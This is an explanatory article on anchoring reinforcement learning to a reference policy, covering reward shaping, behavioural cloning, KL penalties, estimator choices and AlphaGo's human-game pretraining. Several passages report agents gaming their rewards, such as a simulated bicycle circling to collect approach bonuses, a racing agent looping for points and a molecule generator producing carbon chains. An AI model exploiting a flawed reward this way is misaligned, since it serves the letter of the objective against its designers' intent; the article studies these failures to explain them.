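# Anchoring reinforcement learning to a reference policy with demonstrations or KL penalties

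## Rewards, shaping and policies learned from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Nobody shows it the right action. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?), counted this as a great practical advantage, because a trainer only has to specify which situations are good and which to avoid. An agent can therefore, in principle, learn tasks that no human knows how to solve. However, learning is slow because the reward gives the agent so little information.

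Designers therefore often give the agent some knowledge of how to act. They can first train it on recordings of someone doing the task, give it extra rewards for intermediate steps, or penalize it for straying from a policy that already behaves sensibly. For the last of these, they usually use a KL penalty, which is common in language model training. It is appealing partly because extra rewards for intermediate steps can go badly wrong.

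### Policy, return and value

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a small example. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the fourth. It can move forward or back, except at the first position, where it can only move forward. Each move brings a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which brings 100 and ends the task.

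A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. "Always forward" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. Klassen sets γ to 1 here, so the rewards are not discounted. From the first position, "always forward" earns −1 −1 −1 + 100 = 97. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state when the agent follows the policy. Under "always forward" the four positions have values of 97, 98, 99 and 100. Under the coin toss the bicycle needs 16 moves on average, and the first position has a value of 85. Learning shifts the policy towards actions that lead to higher returns, and an optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state.

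### When only success pays

Even the coin-tossing bicycle soon reaches the goal by chance, and from then on it has returns to compare. In many tasks, chance success is rarer. Suppose an agent must make twenty correct choices in a row between two options, and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Until that happens, an attempt with nineteen correct choices scores the same as an attempt with none, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

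Many algorithms follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the expected return fastest. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) shows formally that, under mild assumptions, the length of this gradient approaches zero as rewards become sparser, whatever randomised policy the learner currently has. Training for longer is a poor remedy because, as *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, random exploration is unlikely to find a long and specific path in any reasonable time.

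How much this matters depends on where the learner starts. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles for 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1 for a full solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, its success rate climbed steadily to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining matching dots, it began at 2.4% and ended at 2.5%. The puzzles differ in other ways too, so the starting rate may not be the only cause, but the results fit the theory that a learner can improve by building on its occasional successes.

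### The bicycle that went in circles

The traditional remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate behaviour that makes the task easier to learn. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) is the classic account of its dangers. It describes training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. A penalty for falling over was enough to teach the agent to balance. By Randløv's count, the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, but the falls came quickly, so feedback was plentiful. Riding to a particular place was harder because the agent had to balance and navigate at once.

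In their first experiments, the two researchers rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote, in a passage that Klassen quotes. On each lap, the agent collected the reward while it approached the goal and received no penalty while it moved away.

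The same fault appears in the row of four positions if we add 3 to the reward for each forward move that stops short of the goal. Such a move then earns +2, while a step back still earns −1. Riding straight to the goal now returns 106, but a step forward and a step back together earn +1, and the bicycle can repeat them forever. With no time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than any ride that ends. The designer meant the bonus to guide the agent to the goal, but in the agent's objective it counts like any other reward.

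Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the same kind of bonus in a controlled experiment. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single opening in a line of wall or lava, seeing only a small patch around itself. One version of the reward added a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, without penalizing increases. With no bonus, 19 of 20 runs learned the task. With this bonus, none of 20 did, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Looping was rewarding because moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever yielded about 2.0 in discounted reward, which is of the same order as the reward for reaching the goal.

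### Potential-based shaping

An obvious repair is to charge as much for moving away as one pays for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly when this is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s' by action a then earns the shaping reward

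F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9 as well. A step forward still earns −1 + 3 = +2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Together they earn −2, the same as without shaping. Shaping also adds nothing to the total for a longer loop, because the bicycle ends at the potential it started with. Every route from the first position to the goal earns the same 9 extra points.

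With discounting, a loop of L moves from s back to s collects a shaping reward of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is small but not zero, and is positive if Φ(s) is negative. The agent still gains nothing by looping. When the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the discounted shaping rewards from s to the end add up to −Φ(s) along any path, because the potentials in between cancel. If the agent goes round the loop first, it receives this −Φ(s) L moves later, when it is worth −γᴸΦ(s). Adding the (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) from the loop gives −Φ(s) again. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against a common overstatement of this result. Single moves on a loop may earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise the total by looping.

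The theorem follows from this sum because shaping lowers the value of a state by the same Φ(s) under every policy. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and so does the set of optimal policies. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of reward added to transitions is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies (rescaling the task reward is harmless). A bonus of another form may do no damage in a particular task, but the designer would need to know something about that task to be sure.

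The guarantee covers the best policy but not how easily a learner finds it. In the lava version of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, a potential based on the length of the shortest safe path sped up learning, with a success rate averaged over training of 0.84, against 0.56 without shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance gave 0.45, statistically indistinguishable from no shaping, and more than doubled early deaths, from 22.5% of episodes to 53.3%. This happened because final states must have zero potential and all other potentials in this grid were negative, so falling into the lava raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, that fall earned about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best safe step earned about +0.12. The difference evens out over a whole episode, but a learner whose policy is still close to random has not yet learned this. In the wall version, with a narrower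 view for the agent, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every run without shaping did, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not establish why. These results come from two small grids and one learning algorithm, so the figures may not carry over to other tasks, but they show that shaping can preserve the best policy without making it easier to learn.

A good potential can also be hard to obtain. The ideal choice, as Klassen notes, would be the value of each state under the optimal policy, but if those values were already known, there would be little left to learn. The shortest-path potential required a full map of the grid. People often know what to do in a situation and can demonstrate it, even if they could not assign a numerical value to every situation.

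### Copying a demonstrator

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. It recommends demonstrations to avoid this problem. Nearly all humans would try to finish the course, so an agent that learned by imitating them would too.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to imitate a demonstrator. A policy learns by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, using recorded pairs of states and actions. Training minimises the average of −ln π(a|s) over these pairs, which makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under the policy. In work on language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

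That formula contains no reward, so the learner has no bonus to exploit, but it also has no way to improve on the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator takes the slower of two roads seven times in ten. A perfect clone does the same, because nothing in the training marks the other road as faster. A clone that always picks the most common action may correct a demonstrator's occasional mistakes, but here it would take the slower road every time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes explicit the method's assumption that the expert acts optimally.

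Clones also often fall short of the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a driving-simulator study, explains that training reduces errors in the states the expert visited, but when the clone drives, its small errors lead it into states the expert never demonstrated, where it is more likely to err again. Even without this compounding, a clone that errs on 1% of steps completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success at the task, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also notes.

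Combining the two methods seems natural, because demonstrations can make success likely enough to learn from and rewards can let the learner improve on the demonstrator. The designer then has to decide how far the learner may move from the behaviour it copied, which requires a measure of distance between policies.

### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions it is

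KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is the average, over actions drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much likelier p makes the action than q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order.

Take a state with two actions. The learner's policy π chooses them with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and a reference policy π0, the one it should stay near, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1). Then

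KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats,

KL(π0‖π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), averages over the learner's own actions, so it is large when the learner often does something that the reference policy hardly ever does. It stays small when the learner drops one of the reference policy's rarer actions. For example, if the reference policy takes the first action nine times in ten and the second one time in ten, a learner that always takes the first has a reverse KL of only 0.11. The forward KL, KL(π0‖π), averages over the reference policy's actions and is large when the learner neglects something that the reference policy does. It is infinite for the same learner, which never takes the second action. Behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL, with the demonstrator in place of π0, because its training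 loss equals that KL plus a constant that the learner cannot affect.

### Four ways to use a reference policy

A reference policy is a fixed or slowly changing policy that the learner starts from or must stay close to. Papers also call it the prior, base, teacher or supervised policy. It is often a behavioural clone, but it can also be another trained agent. Reinforcement learning can use the reference policy, or the demonstrations it was trained on, in four ways.

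- Starting weights: the learner begins as a copy of the reference policy. After that, nothing holds it there.
- Demonstrations in the training data: the learner keeps training on the recorded actions alongside its own experience.
- An auxiliary loss: the designer adds a term, such as the cloning loss or a KL divergence, directly to the training loss. The term pulls the policy towards the reference in the states where training computes it. Because it is no part of the reward, the learner does not plan around its future values.
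- A penalty in the reward: the designer subtracts a cost proportional to the divergence, with a weight β, the KL coefficient. The cost then counts towards the return, so an action also bears the cost of any departures from the reference policy that it leads to later.

A single system can use several of these. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, combined all but the penalty.

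A KL penalty cannot lead an agent to circle in quite the way the bicycle agent did, because a KL divergence is never negative and the lowest penalty an agent can get is zero, by copying the reference policy exactly. But the penalty is added to the reward at every step and is not in general a difference of potentials, so the 1999 theorem does not guarantee that adding it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Can a reference policy convey how to act without the distortions that shaping rewards cause, when the penalty that keeps the learner near it is itself part of the reward?

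## What a KL penalty does to the best policy

For a single decision, a few lines of algebra show exactly how a KL penalty changes the best policy. Suppose a learner chooses an action a and receives a reward r(a). A language model that writes one answer fits this description, with the whole answer as the action. With a reference policy π0 and a KL coefficient β, the learner maximises

J(π) = E[r(a)] − β KL(π‖π0),

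where the average runs over the learner's own actions.

### The optimum in closed form

Written out as a sum, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) [ r(a) − β ln( π(a) / π0(a) ) ].

Now multiply each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r(a)/β), and divide by the constant Z that makes the results add up to 1:

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(a) in the sum, π0 cancels and leaves

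J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The learner can influence only the last term. That divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy.

For example, a reference policy might give three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 when their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the more likely actions have lower rewards.

| β | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Average reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
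|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 3.58 |

With β = 1, a reward of 1 multiplies an action's weight by e, about 2.7, so an action that starts at 1% remains unlikely. With β = 0.1, the same reward multiplies the weight by about 22,000.

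The constant Z drops out when we compare two actions:

ln( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = ln( π0(a)/π0(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find the β at which one action overtakes another in probability, which is the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference policy. In the example, the third action overtakes the second at 0.5/ln 29, or about 0.15. The paper also reports a simulation with two good answers, where the one with reward 1 was less probable under the reference policy than the one with reward 0.75. The formula gives a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the most probable answer under the optimised policy did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

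A small KL coefficient β makes the optimal policy very sensitive to differences in reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting for language models, the optimal policy makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative probability stays the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. So when a reasoning model earns 1 for any correct answer, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct answers.

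Reward minus penalty, r(a) − β ln(π*(a)/π0(a)), is the same for every action under the optimal policy, which gives another way to recognise that policy. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove this equality in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* and build a training method on it. In the example, the common value at β = 1 is 0.19. The third action has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.81, because it is more likely than under the reference policy. The first action has a reward of 0, but it is less likely than under the reference policy, so its penalty is −0.19, and subtracting that gives 0.19.

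### Decisions with consequences

When a task has many steps, the learner pays the penalty in every state it visits. The same algebra then holds in each state, with the reward replaced by Q(s, a), the long-run worth of taking action a in state s:

V(s) = β ln Σ π0(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')],

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ).

*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) used a slightly more general form of these equations to train agents on several related tasks while keeping each agent near a shared policy. V(s) is a softened maximum that approaches the best Q available in the state as β shrinks, and the average Q under the reference policy as β grows.

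Since V includes future penalties, the learner takes them into account when choosing earlier actions. Suppose it first chooses between two roads, which the reference policy takes equally often. Each road ends in a choice between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with no reward. The reference policy picks the rewarded action half the time on the familiar road and 1% of the time on the unfamiliar one. The roads are equally good by task reward alone. But with β = 0.1 and no discounting, the familiar road has a value of 0.93 and the unfamiliar one 0.54, so the learner takes the familiar road 98% of the time. It departs from the reference policy at this first choice only to avoid a larger penalty later.

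### A shaping reward plus an entropy bonus

The penalty splits into two parts, an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma:

−β KL(π‖π0) = β E[ln π0(a|s)] + β H(π).

The entropy of the policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

The log-probability term, β ln π0(a|s), depends only on the state and the action, like any bonus a designer might add to the reward. Teh and colleagues say one can think of it as a reward shaping term. Unlike potential-based shaping, however, it can change the best policy. In a one-step task, potential-based shaping adds the same amount for every action, whereas ln π0 here is −0.36, −1.24 and −4.61 for the three actions.

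This bonus is meant to pass on the reference policy's knowledge, but in the example, using it without the entropy term makes the agent do worse than the reference policy. With β = 1, the three actions are worth −0.36, −0.74 and −3.61 in total, so the agent always takes the first action and earns a task reward of 0. Copying the reference policy would have earned 0.155 on average.

Without any task reward, the log-probability term alone would make the learner always take the reference policy's most likely action. The entropy term prevents this by rewarding the learner for spreading probability across actions, and together the two terms make it match the reference policy's action probabilities exactly.

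Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) compared the two versions on melodies in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used it as the reference policy for reinforcement learning that rewarded following rules of music theory. One variant added ln π0 as a plain bonus, so its best policy was deterministic. Two others, Ψ-learning and G-learning, included the entropy term. Listeners preferred the melodies of all three to those of the original network. The plain-bonus variant did about as well as Ψ-learning, and both did better than G-learning.

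That result is only weak evidence that the entropy term is dispensable, because Jaques and colleagues sampled the plain-bonus variant's notes at random after training instead of having it act deterministically. Notes with higher estimated values had higher probabilities. This sampling restored some of the variety that the entropy term would have supplied.

The log-probability term can also be read as a reward. Suppose the demonstrator behind π0 pursued a reward r0 and chose actions as the equations above describe, with β = 1 and a uniform prior over actions. Then ln π0(a|s) equals r0(s, a) + γE[V0(s')] − V0(s), where V0 is the demonstrator's own softened value. The last two terms are potential-based shaping and don't change the best policy, so the KL penalty in effect adds β r0 to the task reward. Under this assumption about the demonstrator, the learner pursues the demonstrator's aims as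 well as the designer's.

### What changes compared with ordinary shaping

A KL penalty offers no net gain like the one the bicycle agent collected on every lap. A single action can earn a bonus, as the first action did above, but only while the learner takes it less often than the reference policy does. As the learner takes the action more often, the bonus shrinks and then becomes a penalty, whereas the bicycle agent's bonus stayed the same however often the agent collected it.

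With a KL penalty, unlike an arbitrary shaping reward, the optimal policy always earns at least as much task reward as the reference policy. Copying the reference policy incurs no penalty, so the optimum's task reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's task reward, and the penalty is never negative. By the same reasoning, the optimum earns at most β KL(π‖π0) less average reward than any other policy π. Always taking the third action has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats, so at β = 0.1 the optimum must earn at least 0.54, and it actually earns 0.92. These bounds apply to the optimum, which training may not reach, and to the reward in the objective. If that reward is only a proxy, the bounds don't guarantee anything about what the designer really wants.

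The drawback of a KL penalty is that it changes the best policy. Unless the reference policy already takes only the best actions, any β above zero leaves some probability on worse ones. Potential-based shaping has no such effect, whatever its size. As the two roads show, a learner can also reduce its penalties by steering towards situations where it loses little by imitating the reference policy, even if the task reward gives it no reason to go there.

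A KL penalty can also rule out actions entirely. If π0(a) is zero, then π*(a) is zero at every β, however large the reward. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) describes the same fact in terms of the divergence, which tends to infinity for behaviour that the reference policy never shows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states the converse, that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy.

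That reassurance can mean little in practice. A neural network that uses a softmax to turn scores into probabilities never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but it can give one a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At β = 0.1, the reward for such an action would have to be 4.6 higher than the reward for a near-certain one for the best policy to make them equally likely. The learner would also have to try the action at least once to discover its reward, and it starts from a policy that almost never takes that action.

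### Updating a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the shift in the optimum differently. They argue that the penalty turns the task into updating a prior belief in light of evidence, rather than distorting a reward.

They first consider a language model trained without the penalty. If one text has the highest reward, the model that maximises reward puts all its probability on that text. They call this distribution collapse, and argue that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. Even if that text really is the best possible, a model that can write nothing else is undesirable.

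Next they treat π0 as a prior distribution over texts. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether the model is optimal, and set the probability of "yes" given a text x to exp(r(x)/β), with rewards shifted so that none is above zero. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior by this probability and rescale, which gives

π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

This is the same π* as before. In the three-action example, the shifted rewards are −1, −0.5 and 0. At β = 1 the probabilities of "yes" are 0.37, 0.61 and 1, and multiplying them by the prior and rescaling gives 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02 again. Training minimizes the policy's reverse KL to this posterior, which is a standard way to approximate Bayesian inference.

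Korbak and colleagues also offer an empirical argument. Reinforcement learning without the KL term leads to degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as the penalised version. They conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises a reward. Korbak generalises the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), by treating alignment as conditioning a prior on evidence about what people prefer.

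The mathematics is right, but the quality of the posterior depends on the prior, which here is the reference policy. If the reference policy in the example gave each action a probability of one third, the same rewards at β = 1 would give the third action a probability of 51% instead of 2%. A designer who chooses a reference policy therefore specifies part of the desired behaviour, whether or not they mean to. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the general point that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define the target.

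This is often welcome for a language model. A pretrained model carries much information about fluent text that no reward model contains, so "prior" is a fair name for it. When the reference is a clone of a mediocre player, the same formula keeps the player's mistakes likely until the reward outweighs them. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it, and a bad reference policy is an example of the first problem.

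The coefficient β fits the Bayesian account less well because it lets the designer choose how strong the evidence is. In ordinary inference, a model of how the data arose determines that strength. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises exp(r) to the tenth power, as if the same evidence had arrived ten times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view so far gives little guidance on such settings.

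The Bayesian account does not rule out collapse either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected return, and argues that a KL term only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, at the low KL coefficients in common use, the optimal policy itself often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a model with little variety. That policy is still a valid posterior. The target distribution in Generative Distributional Control also encodes the designer's preferences, so the method's success does not show that the reward contributes little.

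The shift is a distortion if the reward captures everything the designer wants, as winning does in a game, because any probability that the penalty leaves on worse moves is then a loss. But if the reward leaves out things that the reference policy gets right, the shifted optimum may be closer to what the designer wants than the policy with the highest reward.

### In the reward or in the loss

So far the learner has maximised J exactly, but training code often does something else. No one can sum over every text a language model might write, so programs estimate the divergence from sampled texts, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Write ρ for π0(a)/π(a), the reference policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the learner's. Two estimates are common:

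K1 = −ln ρ, and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Both estimates are correct on average when the learner samples its own tokens, because ρ then averages 1. Many programmers prefer K3 because it usually varies less.

Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an estimate of the KL divergence can have the right average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Updating the policy changes both the estimate's value for a given token and how often the policy samples that token. The true gradient of the divergence includes both effects. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the change in value, while subtracting it from the reward treats it as a fixed number and captures only the change in sampling.

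Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analyzed the four combinations and then trained language models with each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, using coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate and place | Average effect of the penalty | Result in training |
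|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Lowers the reverse KL, as intended | Stable, better scores |
| K1 in the loss | None, only noise | Some runs unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Lowers the reverse KL but raises the forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Lowers the forward KL at each token | Stable, lower scores |

Putting the K1 estimate of the KL penalty in the loss has no average effect on training. A policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradients of their logarithms average to zero over the learner's own samples. The penalty therefore doesn't anchor the policy to the reference, even though the designer believes it does. Shah and colleagues found that the leftover noise could still destabilise learning, as it did in all but one of the Llama runs.

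K3 in the reward is worse, and the derivation by Shah and colleagues suggests why. The training step follows the gradient of the reverse KL minus the forward KL. Close to the reference policy these two nearly cancel, so the penalty barely restrains the learner. Further away, the learner can lower this objective by dropping actions the reference policy takes. Dropping one altogether makes the forward KL infinite while the reverse KL stays finite, so the objective has no lower limit. Shah and colleagues saw collapse at every coefficient they tried, though they attribute it more cautiously to high bias and variance.

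K3 in the loss is the arrangement in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. It does anchor the learner, but to a different optimum. For a single decision, GX-Chen and colleagues give the best policy under a forward KL penalty as

π(a) = β π0(a) / (Λ − r(a)),

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-action example with β = 0.1, this gives about 0.07, 0.06 and 0.87, compared with 0.003, 0.16 and 0.83 under the reverse KL. The worthless first action is now likelier than the second. A forward KL also does not forbid an action that the reference policy never takes, because it averages over the reference policy's actions alone.

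Tang and Munos confirmed in simulations with 100 actions that putting K3 in the loss leads to this other optimum. They call this a bug because the anchoring comes entirely from the ρ − 1 part of the estimate, which is there only to reduce noise.

In tasks with many steps, a learner with the penalty in its loss also fails to plan for future penalties, because the usual implementation ignores how an early token affects later divergences. In the two-roads example, if the program computes the reverse KL gradient correctly in each state but ignores how the choice of road affects later divergences, the learner takes the familiar road 51% of the time instead of 98%.

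Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1, comparing K3 in the loss with three arrangements whose gradients are unbiased: K1 in the reward, K1 in both the reward and the loss, and K3 in both. All three scored higher than K3 in the loss. K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in both places did best on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the model was not trained on.

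In longer runs at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions, on average. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). The advantage therefore seems real in these experiments, but its size and which subject benefits more depend on the model. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and forward KL during training and could not explain the gap with either.

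Tang and Munos found less difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH at β = 0.001. K3 in the loss achieved about the same reward for a given divergence as a correct estimate. They suggest that the forward and reverse KL nearly agree while the learner stays close to the reference policy. When they instead trained the small model to imitate a much larger one, starting far from it, K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence, and the correct gradient did much better. The two papers used different coefficients and tests, so their results on mathematics need not conflict.

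In experiments by Shah and colleagues, scores fell as the penalty's coefficient rose, even when the penalty was computed correctly. On a task about predicting the behaviour of code, the best run had no KL penalty. The penalty did help when the learner trained on samples from outdated copies of itself, a common way to speed up large runs. In that setting, training was unstable without a penalty, and either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss kept it stable.

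### Four questions for every case

Agents in games, robots and language models use reference policies in different ways, but the same four questions apply to each.

- **Does the anchor change the best policy?** A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient generally does, and so does an auxiliary loss that stays on. Starting from the reference policy's weights leaves the best policy as it was, although it can affect which policy training finds. The size of the change matters too, as does whether the task reward states the whole aim.

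- **Can it be gamed?** The penalty itself offers no surplus, but a learner can exploit a faulty task reward in ways that the reference policy makes cheap. When Jaques and colleagues applied their method to designing drug-like molecules, they saw that the model could score well by producing long chains of carbon atoms, and they had to add extra penalties. Carbon was already very common under their reference policy. A learner may also spend its KL allowance early in a task and imitate cheaply afterwards.

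- **Does it still act at the end of training?** Starting weights can wear off. In the melody experiment, a learner with the same starting weights but no anchor ended up choosing notes that were, by the original network's standards, about as unlikely as random ones. Designers can also reduce β over time or let the reference policy move. Teh and colleagues point out that if a shared policy follows a single learner and there is no extra entropy bonus, the two become equal, the penalty falls to zero, and the learner ends up simply maximising its return.

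- **What happens where the reference policy is wrong?** A mild preference for a bad action is easy to overcome, but near-certainty requires a large reward or a small β. The trouble can also come from misplaced confidence: *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) links a reference policy with too little variance to slow, unstable learning. Much therefore depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that the learner will actually reach.

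## Pretraining on demonstrations in Go and Atari

The simplest way to use a reference policy is to start reinforcement learning from its weights, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, its Go program. Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The network predicted the human player's move in 57.0% of positions outside the training data, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group.

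A second network started with the imitation network's weights and trained by playing against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for the moves in between. Its training no longer included a term that kept it close to human moves. Without looking ahead, it won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network and 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. An earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

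The complete program also searched ahead, using a policy network to suggest moves to examine. The imitation network worked better for this than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The search gave each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The probabilities learned from human games therefore influence the search most at first and less as evidence accumulates, whereas a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient does not fade.

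### What AlphaGo Zero shows about a human start

A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from random weights, without human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

That match shows that a program can do without a human start, but not whether such a start held the older program back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a new training method. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with supervised training on human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. This result is consistent with a lasting handicap from the human start, but AlphaGo Master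 also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, which may explain the loss instead.

AlphaGo Zero found many human ideas by itself, including several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play. It later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did but played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train.

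Go suits learning from scratch unusually well, though. When a program plays itself, one side wins every game, so even random play produces wins to learn from. The program also has the exact rules and can simulate as many games as training requires. An agent that must find a rare reward on its own has neither advantage.

### Initial values as shaping

AlphaGo's policy networks output probabilities for moves. Many other agents instead learn Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In Q-learning, the agent corrects its estimate after each step:

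Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ].

The maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state, and α is the learning rate. The term in square brackets is the prediction error.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing initial Q-values, which the designer has to do anyway. Suppose one learner starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s), while another starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same updates to their Q-values.

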